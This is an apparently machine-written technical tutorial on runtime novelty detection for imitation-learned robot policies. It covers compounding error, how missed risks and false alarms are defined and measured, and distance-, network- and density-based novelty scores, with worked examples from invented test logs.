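# Novelty detection for identifying unsafe states in learned robot and agent policies

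## Why policies learned from demonstrations need a monitor

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a system learned from. A robot controlled by a trained neural network usually copes with situations that resemble its training data but can behave unpredictably in others. Engineers therefore run a second program beside it, called a runtime monitor, which scores how unfamiliar each new situation is and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The alarm is meant to warn of failure, but unfamiliarity is sometimes a poor predictor of failure, and this mismatch causes much of the difficulty in building or judging a monitor.

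Most of the robots discussed here learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task many times while a recorder stores the camera and joint-sensor readings at each moment, along with what the person made the arm do. A network then trains on these pairs until its output for a given observation is close to the demonstrator's action. The result is a *policy*, the learned rule that maps what a robot or agent observes to what it does next. The simplest form of this method is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of demonstrations. A *rollout* is one complete run of the policy, from the start to success, failure or time-out.

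In Square, a simulated task from the open-source Robomimic benchmark, a robot arm must pick up a square nut and put it on a peg. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for this task that succeeded in 90 percent of 1,000 rollouts under ordinary conditions. They illustrate six ways this policy failed: the nut slipped out of the gripper early, slipped out late, landed on the peg tilted upward, landed tilted downward, landed slightly tilted, or was never picked up. A classifier trained on examples of slipping might miss tilting, which is one reason Xu and colleagues build their monitors from successful runs alone.

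### How a small error grows

Suppose the gripper closes on the square a few millimetres off centre. The demonstrators gripped it properly, so the training data contain few or no images of a square hanging at this angle. The policy still outputs an action, but it has little or nothing similar to imitate. That action is likely to be worse than usual, and it moves the arm even further from the recorded states. Roboticists call this compounding error.

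Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss of a policy learned from demonstrations can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. If the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in states taken from the demonstrator's own runs, and the task has T steps, the expected number of mistakes in a rollout can reach T²ε. This is because the policy has a chance of about ε of leaving the demonstrated path at each step, and once off the path it may go wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. With T = 200 and ε = 0.0001, a test on the demonstrator's data would suggest Tε = 0.02 mistakes per run, but the bound allows up to T²ε = 4.

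Some tasks do reach this quadratic growth. In others, a competent operator could get back on course within a few steps of a mistake, and for these Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation). Developers run the policy and have the expert supply the correct action for each state it visited. They then add those states and actions to the training data and train again. With this method, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T. It takes up the expert's time, however, and most developers still train on a fixed set of demonstrations.

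Counting mistakes suits a game controller with a few buttons better than a robot arm, whose actions are continuous and never exactly match the demonstrator's. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) found that the worst case is more severe with continuous actions. A policy's error in execution can exceed its error on the training distribution by a factor that grows exponentially with task length, even in a stable system, where the effect of a small disturbance fades on its own. Their proof uses two possible systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Any policy that imitates the demonstrator closely enough must make one of them unstable, so that small deviations grow.

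The theorem covers only smooth policies that are deterministic or add the same kind of noise everywhere, and it does not apply when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. For systems that are unstable to begin with, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that every method relying on demonstrations alone fails in the worst case. A policy that puts the square on the peg nine times in ten is evidently far from the worst case. Still, the theory shows that a low error on held-out demonstrations does not guarantee that the policy will behave well once its own actions determine what it observes next.

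### What current policies output

Current policies usually generate an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions produced at once. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk before the policy receives a new observation. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce a chunk. A flow policy learns which direction to move from noise towards actions, and usually needs fewer steps. Because both start from random noise, the same observation can yield different chunks. This variation is useful when demonstrators grasped the square from several sides, but an unlucky sample can make a rollout fail even in a familiar scene.

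Researchers disagree about whether chunks cure compounding error. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent error from growing exponentially in stable systems. In less benign systems, they show, adding noise to the expert's actions during data collection can prevent it. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that executing long chunks helps in practice for a different reason. Human demonstrators act partly from memory, while most policies receive only the last frame or two, and a long chunk makes up for the missing history. In their experiments, the missing history mattered more than compounding error, though they compared the two explanations directly on only one furniture-assembly task.

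On either account, a monitor that computes its score once per chunk cannot respond to a square that slips just after the chunk begins until the next observation arrives. Zeng and colleagues put the longest executed stretches in leading systems at half a second to a second.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers typically adapt it from a model pretrained on internet data. Agia (2026), in the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, reports that despite this pretraining, VLAs remain highly sensitive to an object's shape and position, to lighting, and to the phrasing of the instruction. He adds that with a pretrained model it is hard to tell whether the training data cover a given scene densely enough for reliable behaviour. He also argues, from the variety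 of the world and experience with self-driving cars, that deployed robots will eventually meet situations their training did not prepare them for, however large the dataset, and the failure rates measured so far give little reason to doubt this.

### Novelty and risk

*Novelty* is how much a state differs from the training or calibration data. Calibration data are rollouts held out from training and used to set the monitor's threshold. *Risk* is how likely the policy is to fail or become unsafe from a state, whether or not the state is novel. Novelty and risk often rise together, so they are easy to confuse.

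| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | The arm carries a firmly held square through open space. A novelty detector stays silent, correctly. | The square is just above the peg, as in every demonstration, and a few millimetres decide the outcome. A novelty detector stays silent and misses the danger. |
| **Novel** | The robot wipes a table with a towel of a new colour, and the policy handles it. A novelty detector raises a false alarm. | The square hangs from the gripper at an angle that no demonstration contains. A novelty detector raises an alarm, correctly. |

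*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls the tight insertion a bottleneck. Its other examples are bringing a fork close to someone's mouth and setting an object on a shelf without disturbing its neighbours. A demonstrator passes through such states every time, so they are among the most familiar, but familiarity doesn't indicate how precise the next movement has to be. In the paper's simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, a policy trained with help requests based on both novelty and risk succeeded in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 49 when either measure was removed.

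Novelty detectors can raise alarms during many runs that succeed. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tests a pure novelty detector that works on the *embedding*, the vector of numbers a network uses to represent an observation internally. The detector groups the embeddings from successful runs into clusters and measures how far a new one lies from the nearest cluster. Across five tasks, some with deliberately altered objects or starting positions, it raised an alarm in 76 percent of the successful rollouts. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem on physical robots. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, most of their methods flagged nearly everything once the scene changed. They add that many of the successful runs in the changed scenes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm, so the false-alarm rate depends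 heavily on what counts as a success.

Xu and colleagues trained policies to clean up a spill with white and grey towels, then gave them a green one. With the green towel, the flow policy succeeded in 76 percent of 50 rollouts and the diffusion policy in 52 percent. The diffusion policy had succeeded in 82 percent with the familiar towels. The green towel was harmless in many rollouts and may well have contributed to failure in others. Each cell of the table therefore describes a state for a given policy. New colours can't be permanently classified as harmless, and retraining a policy can move a state to a different cell.

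A failure that begins in a familiar state leads to unfamiliar ones. Once the square has slipped, it lies where no demonstrator left it, and novelty rises. Xu and colleagues saw their score jump on the Square task at the moment the gripper lost its hold. Römer and colleagues sorted rollouts by outcome and by whether they had altered the conditions. Their novelty score was higher on average in failures under familiar conditions than in successes under novel ones. Novelty scores can thus detect many failures that start at a bottleneck, but the alarm may sound only after the square has dropped.

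Novelty detection entered robotics partly through learned navigation. A network that steers or predicts collisions from camera images is unreliable in surroundings unlike its training data, so designers added a detector for unfamiliar images and had the robot behave more cautiously when it fired. The idea of a robot that requests help came from interactive imitation learning, the family of methods that grew out of DAgger. In HG-DAgger, a person watches continuously and takes over at will, which becomes impractical with a fleet of robots. Hoque and colleagues describe how later methods let the robot's own software decide when to hand over control. SafeDAgger requests help when it predicts a large difference between the policy's action and the supervisor's, and LazyDAgger refines it so that control switches less often. EnsembleDAgger relies on novelty, which it estimates from disagreement among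 several copies of the policy. These methods exist mainly to gather better training data, but at each step they decide whether the policy should carry on alone, as a monitor does after deployment.

### The parts of a monitor

A monitor needs a score, a threshold and a response. The score is a single number computed at each time step from the observation, the action chunk, or both, with higher values meaning more novelty or more risk. The threshold may be constant or may change during the rollout, since a score that is normal during the insertion could be alarming while the arm is still approaching the square. The simplest rule raises an alarm at time t when s(t) > η(t), where s is the score and η is the threshold. Römer and colleagues use a stricter rule that sums an observation score and an action score separately over a short window and raises an alarm only when both sums are too high.

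After an alarm, the robot responds by stopping, switching to a safe fallback controller, or calling a person. This response deserves as much thought as the score. Stopping does little harm when the arm is hovering over a peg, but it could be the wrong thing to do when the arm is holding a full cup at an angle. Calling a person helps only if someone can answer before the failure is complete.

Building a monitor involves defining a miss, choosing a score, setting the threshold, testing, and deploying, in that order. A threshold is valid only for the score and policy that produced the calibration data, so if either changes, the engineer has to set the threshold again. A test is informative only on rollouts that weren't used in the earlier steps. All of these steps depend on the definition of a miss, which engineers may disagree about. Xu and colleagues count a square that comes to rest slightly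 tilted on the peg as a failure, for example, but another engineer might accept it. The missed-risk rate is the share of failed or unsafe rollouts in which the monitor raised no alarm, so it has no fixed denominator until someone decides which rollouts count as failed or unsafe.

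## Defining a missed risk

The share of failures that a monitor misses depends on whether researchers count single states or whole rollouts, and on when an alarm must come to qualify as a warning. They make these choices differently, and changing the timing rule alone can triple the miss rate on the same rollouts.

In an invented test log, a robot attempts the Square task 200 times with a 60-second limit per attempt, and fails 40 times. The monitor raises an alarm in 34 of the 40 failures and in 16 of the 160 successes. For each failure, an annotator marks the *failure onset*, the first moment when the mistake is apparent or a human would take over. The first alarm comes at or before onset in 22 failures, and in 17 of these the monitor's score is also above the threshold at some point after onset. The first alarm comes after onset in 12 failures, and the other 6 have no alarm.

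### States or rollouts

Six of the 40 failed rollouts had no alarm, so the missed-risk rate per rollout is 15 percent. The per-state rate is the fraction of risky states whose score does not cross the threshold. It is hard to interpret, although it can look more precise because a single rollout supplies a hundred or more states.

Computing a miss rate requires labeling every state in a failed rollout as risky or not, and several labeling schemes are reasonable. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang et al., 2026) compares four of them for training VLA-TuG, a small network that predicts failure from a VLA's embeddings. The same schemes give very different miss rates when used for evaluation. For example, a failed rollout might last 150 policy steps of 0.4 seconds each, with onset at step 50 and a score that stays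 above the threshold from step 60 to the end.

| Steps labelled risky | Number of steps | Steps missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of the failed rollout | 150 | 59 (39%) |
| Every step up to and including onset | 50 | 50 (100%) |
| Onset and the six steps before it | 7 | 7 (100%) |
| Everything from six steps before onset to the end | 107 | 16 (15%) |

Per rollout, this is simply a failure with an alarm four seconds after onset.

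Neighbouring states are also far from independent. The camera image barely changes in 0.4 seconds, so a monitor that misses one state will probably miss the next. For rollouts of equal length, statisticians approximate the number of independent observations as

n = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of states, m is the number per rollout, and ρ is the correlation between states in the same rollout. Forty failed rollouts of 150 steps contain 6,000 states, but if ρ is 0.5 they carry about as much information as 79 independent ones. An error bar that treats all 6,000 as independent would be almost nine times too narrow.

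A per-state miss rate also gives long failures more weight than short ones. For example, a monitor might miss all 50 risky states in each of nine failed rollouts, but flag all 1,550 risky states in a tenth, where the robot gets stuck. The per-state miss rate is then 450/2,000, or 22.5 percent, even though the monitor missed nine of the ten failures.

False alarm rates have a similar problem. A monitor that raises an alarm in 1 percent of safe states would flag 78 percent of successful 150-step rollouts if alarms were independent across states, but only 1 percent if it gave the same result for every state in a rollout. Real monitors fall in between, so a per-state rate can't be converted into a per-rollout rate without data from the rollouts. Per-state rates help an engineer find the parts of a task where the score is too low. But the robot stops or calls for help at the first alarm, so the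 per-rollout rate is closer to what an operator experiences.

### When an alarm counts

The most lenient rule accepts an alarm at any step of a failed rollout. Xu and colleagues use it, as do Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) in *ReAP*, which tests a monitor that predicts the consequences of an action chunk before the robot executes it. STAC, a monitor in Agia's dissertation, checks whether successive action chunks agree. Podolinsky and colleagues list it among the methods evaluated without annotated failure times, so an alarm at any step counts there too. This rule gives the 15 percent miss rate in the log. It suits a monitor meant to end hopeless runs or sort recordings afterwards, but it is a poor guide to prevention because an alarm counts even if it comes half a minute after the square hit the floor.

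For VLA-TuG, Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm only if it occurs at or before onset. The *early miss rate* is the share of failed rollouts without such an alarm. In the log, it is 18/40, or 45 percent. This rate is the better figure when the response is meant to prevent the failure. It can still be too low, because an alarm two seconds into the rollout counts even if a harmless shadow triggered it. Ten percent of the successful rollouts in the log have an alarm, so perhaps as many as four of the 40 failures would have had one by coincidence.

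Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use nearly the opposite rule, counting a failure as detected only if the score exceeds the threshold at or after onset. They report earlier alarms separately. In the log, this rule counts 29 of the 40 failures as detected, made up of the 12 whose first alarm was late and the 17 in which the score was above the threshold both before and after onset. The other 11 (27.5 percent) count as missed, including five in which the monitor raised an alarm before onset but the score had dropped below the threshold by onset.

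That rule fits their experiment, though it would be a strange one for judging prevention. They caused 230 of their 320 failures deliberately, for example by forcing the gripper open or overlaying simulated blood on the camera image, and an alarm that precedes the cause can't be a response to it. Using the wrist camera, their monitor missed 4.4 percent of failures and responded an average of 0.98 seconds after onset. It missed 12.2 percent of natural failures and 1.3 percent of induced ones, so the overall miss rate depends heavily on the proportion of failures that were induced.

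If engineers publish when each failure began and when the score was above the threshold, anyone can compute the miss rate under whichever rule suits the application.

### The other measures

The measures below use the any-step rule unless the table gives another. For the time-based measures, we assume that every failed rollout in the log runs to the 60-second limit and that the 34 first alarms come an average of 30 seconds in. For rollout i, tᵢ is the time of the first alarm and Tᵢ is the rollout's length.

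| Measure | Formula | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-risk rate, M | failed rollouts with no alarm ÷ failed rollouts | 6/40 = 15% |
| Early miss rate | failed rollouts with no alarm at or before onset ÷ failed rollouts | 18/40 = 45% |
| False-alarm rate, F | successful rollouts with an alarm ÷ successful rollouts | 16/160 = 10% |
| Unwarned failures per rollout | failed rollouts with no alarm ÷ all rollouts | 6/200 = 3% |
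| Precision | failed rollouts with an alarm ÷ all rollouts with an alarm | 34/50 = 68% |
| Balanced accuracy | ½[(1 − M) + (1 − F)] | 87.5% |
| Normalised detection time, D | mean of tᵢ/Tᵢ over failed rollouts, with 1 for each miss | (34 × 0.5 + 6)/40 = 0.575 |
| Time-weighted accuracy | ½[(1 − D) + (1 − F)] | 66% |

Balanced accuracy gives successes and failures equal weight, regardless of how many there are of each. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 50 percent, and so does one that always raises an alarm. Ordinary accuracy is the share of all rollouts that the monitor classifies correctly. In this log, 80 percent of the rollouts succeed, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would have an ordinary accuracy of 80 percent.

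Xu and colleagues also report a "weighted accuracy", and its formula needs care. In the first version of their paper it is

β(1 − M) + (1 − β)(1 − F),

where β is the share of rollouts that succeeded. They describe the measure as showing how well a method matches the true distribution of successes and failures. To do that, the detection rate, 1 − M, would have to carry the share of failures, and the result would be ordinary accuracy. The printed formula attaches the share of successes to it instead, which gives more weight to whichever outcome is rarer.

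In the log, the printed formula gives 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 86 percent, and ordinary accuracy is 178/200 = 89 percent. These are close only because the monitor does about equally well on failures and successes. A monitor that raises an alarm in every rollout would get 80 percent under the printed formula and 20 percent under ordinary accuracy. Giving rare failures extra weight is defensible, but Xu and colleagues cite weighted accuracy as evidence that their preferred score represents the true distribution better than the alternatives do. If they computed it as printed, it shows instead that the score does well on the rarer outcome.

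Papers also define detection time differently. Xu and colleagues average the time from the start of the rollout to the alarm. They evidently leave out rollouts with no alarm, since they report no detection time when a monitor flags nothing. A monitor that catches only the obvious, early failures can therefore look fast. Liu and colleagues divide the time by the length of the rollout and assign each missed failure a value of 1, as in the table.

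Even then, detection time means little without the false-alarm rate. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a VLA called π0, the fastest monitor was Diff-DAgger, which uses the policy's training loss as a sign of uncertainty. Its detection time was 0.163 and its time-weighted accuracy was 0.454. Applying the formula in the table to those numbers gives a false-alarm rate of about 93 percent, so Diff-DAgger was early because it raised an alarm in almost every rollout.

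All of these figures depend on the threshold. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, Podolinsky and colleagues plot the early detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and report the area under the curve. They stop at a false-alarm rate of 40 percent because they consider monitors above that rate impractical. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) plot precision against detection time, again assigning missed failures a detection time of 1. This penalises a monitor that detects failures early only because it raises alarms constantly. However, precision depends on how often the policy fails, so the areas under their curves are hard to compare between policies with different success rates.

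### Precision when failures are rare

Precision is the chance that an alarm is a true failure. It depends on the *failure prevalence*, π, the share of all rollouts that fail. By Bayes' rule,

precision = π(1 − M) / [π(1 − M) + (1 − π)F].

In the log, π is 20 percent and precision is 68 percent. Suppose the developers improve the policy until it fails in 2 percent of rollouts, and the monitor's miss and false-alarm rates stay the same. Of 10,000 rollouts, 200 fail and the monitor flags 170 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 that succeed. Of the 1,150 alarms, 170 are real, so precision falls to about 15 percent. To get back to 68 percent without missing more failures, the engineer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to about 0.8 percent.

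An operator who finds that six out of seven alarms are false may start to ignore them. The robot is still safer than before, because unwarned failures per rollout, which equal πM, have dropped from 3 percent to 0.3 percent. An operator can use precision to judge how much to trust an alarm, and an owner can use πM to judge how often the robot will fail without one. A monitor can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

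Test sets usually contain a far higher share of failures than a deployment would, because researchers need enough failures to measure detection. Huang and colleagues tested 320 failed rollouts and 80 successful ones. They detected 306 of the failures and had false alarms in 2 of the successes, so precision was over 99 percent. If only 2 percent of rollouts failed, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 44 percent. This assumes that failures in deployment are as easy to detect as those in the test, which is doubtful when the researchers induced most of the test failures.

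Podolinsky and colleagues derive a minimum precision from the formula, using the highest false-alarm rate and the lowest early detection rate that their calibration guarantees allow. This minimum is conservative because the overall detection rate is at least as high as the early detection rate. On LIBERO-X, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the minimum ranged from 58 to 71 percent, depending on the target false-alarm rate. But about 58 percent of the rollouts failed, so the lower end of that range is about the precision that a monitor would reach by raising alarms at random.

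### Who labels the failure and its onset

In simulation, a program usually decides whether a rollout succeeded, for instance by testing whether the square is on the peg at the end. This test is consistent, but it doesn't identify the onset of a failure. On a physical robot, a person who stops the run provides both the outcome and the onset. However, the recorded time includes the person's reaction time, and nobody learns whether the policy would have recovered. This second problem grows after deployment, when the monitor's alarms also stop rollouts.

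Podolinsky and colleagues label their videos with a vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The model takes the full video of a failed rollout and returns the type of failure and an approximate onset. It then processes a slowed clip around that time to narrow the onset to a single frame. If the robot is stuck but made no distinct mistake, the onset is the moment an operator would take over. If the robot is only too slow, the onset is the end of the rollout, so any alarm counts as early. The labels cost about one cent per failed rollout, which makes large annotated datasets affordable. However, if the model consistently placed the onset a little late, every monitor would look better at early detection.

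Huang and colleagues average the times marked by three annotators, separately for each camera, except for failures they induced in simulation. Averaging works well when annotators differ by a fraction of a second, but less well when they disagree about what went wrong. If two mark the grip slipping at 10 seconds and the third marks the drop at 16 seconds, the mean is 12 seconds, when neither event happened.

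Small shifts in the marked onset matter because many alarms come close to it. In Huang and colleagues' study, the mean delay ranged from 0.07 seconds, for simulated blood on the image, to 3.44 seconds, for a needle that started in an unfamiliar position. If four of the 12 late alarms in the log came within a second after onset, an annotator who marked each onset a second later would turn them into early alarms. That would lower the early miss rate from 45 to 35 percent without any change to the monitor.

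Seligmann and colleagues avoid onset labels. They argue that annotation is laborious and that the choice of a moment is arbitrary when a policy may retry a step it has failed. If an arm drops a block, picks it up and drops it again, either drop could be labeled the onset. This is a good objection for long tasks with many chances to recover. But for a mistake that can't be undone, such as spilling a drink, an annotator can usually identify the onset, and without that label nobody can tell whether the alarm came in time to prevent the spill.

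Disagreement about the outcome has larger effects than disagreement about onset. Suppose an engineer shares Xu and colleagues' doubts about slow or jerky successes and relabels 10 of the 16 flagged successes as failures. There are now 50 failures, 44 of them flagged. The missed-risk rate falls from 15 to 12 percent, the false-alarm rate falls from 10 to 4 percent, and precision rises from 68 to 88 percent. The new labels may be right, but the engineer reviewed only flagged rollouts, and some of the 144 unflagged successes may have been just as jerky. Annotators should therefore work from criteria written before the test and label the videos without seeing the alarms.

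### Rollouts that run on after the failure

A successful rollout usually ends when the robot completes the task, while a failed one often continues to the time limit. In Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-X data, the most common failure was acting on the wrong object, which began an average of 5.8 seconds into the rollout. Judging by the rollouts labelled as time-outs, the limit was 60 seconds. If a wrong-object rollout runs that long, about 14 policy steps come before the failure begins and about 135 after. Under the any-step rule, each of those later steps is another chance to detect the failure. Successful rollouts are shorter, so they offer fewer chances for a false alarm.

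This especially favours a monitor whose score accumulates, such as STAC, which adds up the disagreement between successive action chunks and compares the total with a fixed threshold. The total never decreases, so a long enough rollout may cross the threshold even if the robot's behaviour is no more erratic than usual. In nearly all of Xu and colleagues' simulations, STAC detected failures only after the average successful rollout had ended. A plain timer, set slightly above the longest successful run, would catch every failure that continues to the time limit, with hardly any false alarms. Engineers should include such a timer as a baseline, because a monitor that can't beat it adds little. Seligmann and colleagues build a similar comparison into their detection time by setting it to 1 for a miss, on the assumption that the time limit will reveal the failure.

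Normalising the times makes the inflation worse. If the engineer doubles the time limit in the log to 120 seconds, the same alarms at 30 seconds come a quarter of the way through the failed rollouts instead of halfway. Detection time improves from 0.575 to about 0.36, and time-weighted accuracy from 66 to 77 percent, though no alarm came sooner. The monitor may also raise alarms during the extra minute in some of the six failures it had missed. If it does so in three, the missed-risk rate halves to 7.5 percent. The early miss rate stays at 45 percent, as long as no onset is at the time limit. An engineer who wants to credit late alarms can accept them for a fixed number of seconds after onset, based on how long a person or a fallback controller would still have to limit the damage.

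## Scoring how unfamiliar an observation is

A novelty score requires only data from successful runs, so an engineer can build one before the policy has failed. The methods differ mainly in whether they keep every observation from those runs, a few summary statistics, or the weights of a trained network, and this choice determines which unfamiliar states they miss.

In an invented example, demonstrators steer a gripper around a post, passing 4 cm to its left in half the runs and 4 cm to its right in the others. The gripper passes half a centimetre above or below its usual height. Each observation consists of the gripper's sideways position relative to the post and its height relative to the usual height, both in centimetres. The training data are the points (−4, −0.5), (−4, 0.5), (4, −0.5) and (4, 0.5).

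The policy then receives two new observations. In the *head-on approach*, at (0, 0), the gripper is at the usual height and moving straight towards the post. In the *high pass*, at (4, 2), it is on the usual right-hand path but 1.5 cm above the highest demonstration. The head-on approach ends in a collision, while the high pass is probably harmless.

### Distances

The most direct score is the distance from the new observation x to its nearest neighbour among the training observations xᵢ:

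s(x) = minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖.

The head-on approach is √(4² + 0.5²) = 4.03 from the nearest demonstration and the high pass is 1.5 away, so the collision course correctly gets the higher score. The method requires no assumptions about the shape of the data, but it has to store all of it. With 200 demonstrations of 150 steps and 274 numbers per observation, a plain search takes about 8 million multiplications per step. A graphics processor can do this easily, but the number grows with every added demonstration.

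Nearest-neighbour distance depends on units. If the engineer records height in millimetres and leaves the sideways position in centimetres, the head-on approach scores 6.4 and the high pass 15, which reverses their order. The distance is also less informative in many dimensions. Two random points from a standard normal distribution in 274 dimensions are about 23 apart, give or take 1, so the nearest training point is hardly nearer than the rest. The problem is smaller for embeddings because their features are correlated, but it is still one reason to compress them first.

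The Mahalanobis distance solves the problem of units by measuring distance from the mean of the training data, μ, relative to how much the data vary in each direction:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix. In the example, the mean is (0, 0), the variances are 16 and 0.25, and the two numbers are uncorrelated. The high pass scores √(4²/16 + 2²/0.25) = 4.12. The head-on approach scores 0, lower than the 1.41 of every demonstration, because the average of passing left and passing right is hitting the post. A single mean and covariance fit data with one typical value, and they can fail badly when demonstrators solve a task in two distinct ways.

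Seligmann and colleagues apply this distance to VLAs, using the features just before the output layer, where the network has one vector for each future action in the chunk. They fit a separate mean and covariance at each position and take the largest squared distance as the score. On a drawer task with a VLA called X-VLA, pooling all the positions worsened the area under their curve of precision against detection time from 0.19 to 0.24 (lower is better). Their whole monitor, which includes a second detector based on actions, added 1 to 3 milliseconds per chunk.

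When there are fewer training observations than features, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, so engineers add a small constant λ to its diagonal. Seligmann and colleagues recommend λ = 10⁻⁶. With that value, a deviation of only 0.01 in a direction in which the training data never varied adds 0.01²/10⁻⁶ = 100 to the squared distance. Such a deviation could be a valuable early sign or just noise in the network.

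A cheaper compromise combines principal component analysis (PCA) with k-means clustering. PCA finds the directions in which the training data vary most and discards the others. K-means then divides the compressed data into K groups, each with a centre cₖ, and the score is the distance to the nearest centre:

s(x) = minₖ ‖W(x − μ) − cₖ‖,

where W is the matrix that performs the compression. The monitor stores only W, μ and the centres, and a step requires only K distances. With one direction and two centres, the example reduces to the sideways position, with centres at −4 and 4. The head-on approach scores 4, but the high pass scores 0 because PCA has discarded height. This can be a serious loss in robotics, since a direction in which demonstrators barely vary is often one in which the task demands precision.

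### Errors of a trained network

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Developers train it on successful data and use the reconstruction error as the score:

s(x) = ‖x − g(h(x))‖²,

where h compresses and g reconstructs. Each score costs one pass through the network, which can be expensive if the output is a full image.

When the autoencoder fails, it is usually because it also reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well. The simplest autoencoder for the example, a linear one that keeps a single number, would store the sideways position and fill in the average height, so it would reconstruct the head-on approach perfectly. The table compares the scores so far and includes a demonstration's own score for reference. For nearest-neighbour distance, this reference score is the distance to the closest other demonstration.

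| Score | Each demonstration | Head-on approach | High pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1.00 | 4.03 | 1.50 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.41 | 0 | 4.12 |
| PCA (one direction) with two centres | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Linear autoencoder | 0.25 | 0 | 4.00 |

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, tested an autoencoder on two sets of robot recordings. BotFails, which they created, contains ten tasks that people performed by remote control, with some mistakes and harmless oddities. The other set shows a learned policy soldering. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that an anomalous frame scores higher than a normal one. The autoencoder reached 81.1 percent on soldering but 49.9 percent on BotFails, about the same as guessing, and testing on soldering alone would not have revealed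 this.

Random network distillation replaces reconstruction with an arbitrary task. The developer creates a target network with random weights and freezes it, then trains a second network, the predictor, to match the target's output on successful data. The score is the gap between them:

s(x) = ‖f_target(x) − f_predictor(x)‖².

The target's output has no meaning, but the predictor can learn to match it only where it has training data, so the gap between their outputs should widen elsewhere. Xu and colleagues feed both networks the observation and the action chunk, so an unfamiliar observation or an unfamiliar action chunk can raise the score. FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, gives the two networks only the observation embedding and scores the actions separately.

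Each score requires two network passes. As before, the method usually fails because the predictor generalises too well. If both networks were linear, the predictor could learn the target exactly from the four points in the example, and the score would be zero everywhere. The target must be complex enough that a predictor trained to match it on the demonstrations doesn't also match it elsewhere. No formula gives the right complexity, so the developer has to test for it.

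### Density and logpZO

The remaining approach estimates the probability density of familiar observations and treats low density as novelty. Xu and colleagues do this with flow matching, the method behind flow policies. They mix each training observation O with random noise Z in proportions set by s, which runs from 0 to 1, and train a network f to predict the direction from one to the other:

O[s] = O + s(Z − O), f(O[s], s) ≈ Z − O.

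Following the network's predictions from s = 0 to s = 1 carries an observation to a point in the space of noise, Z_O. Familiar observations should arrive where standard normal noise is common. The density of the observation itself then follows from

log p(O) = log p(Z_O) + ∫₀¹ ∇·f ds.

The integral accounts for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space. One of Xu and colleagues' scores, lopO, is the negative of log p(O). The integral is hard to estimate in many dimensions, so their new score, logpZO, omits it and uses only the squared length ‖Z_O‖².

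Leaving out the integral can make logpZO miss an unfamiliar observation. If each point in the post example stands for a small cloud of observations, the data are symmetric around the head-on approach. The flow therefore leaves that point where it is, at the centre of the noise distribution, and logpZO gives it the lowest possible score, zero. Including the integral would have revealed the problem, because the flow squeezes the nearly empty region around the post as it moves it to the centre. In practice, errors in estimating the integral may do more harm than leaving it out. Rolland and colleagues found logpZO about 7 percentage points more accurate than lopO on each of their two datasets.

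Xu and colleagues' step-by-step recipe also simplifies the calculation by replacing the full path with a single step, Z_O = O + f(O, 0), which requires one network pass. Familiar observations give values close to normal noise only with the full path, although Xu and colleagues state that they also do so with the single step. At s = 0 the network's input contains no noise, so its best prediction of Z − O is the average, −O, if the noise is independent of the observation. A perfectly trained network would therefore give Z_O = 0 for every familiar observation. The one-step score measures how far the network's output is from −O, which is closer to a reconstruction error than to a density. It isn't a probability, though it may still detect failures well.

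Even an exact density can be a misleading measure of novelty. Rolland and colleagues cite earlier work in which flow models, which compute exact densities, often gave anomalous images a higher likelihood than normal ones.

### Pixels or embeddings

Any of these scores can take raw camera images as input, but pixel values are a poor measure of what matters to a task. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers. If a lamp dims and every number falls by 5, the squared distance from the original image is 30,000 × 5² = 750,000. If the nut tilts in the gripper and changes a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by 40 in each colour, the squared distance is 300 × 40² = 480,000, so by this measure the dimmed lamp is more novel than the tilted nut.

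The policy's own embedding is smaller and already available, since the policy computes it to choose an action. Training also encourages the network to represent what predicts the demonstrator's actions, so a change that matters to the task should move the embedding further than a change in lighting would. But if the policy has learned to ignore something important, the embedding may omit it too. If a dry table and a wet one produce the same embedding, no score computed from it can distinguish them.

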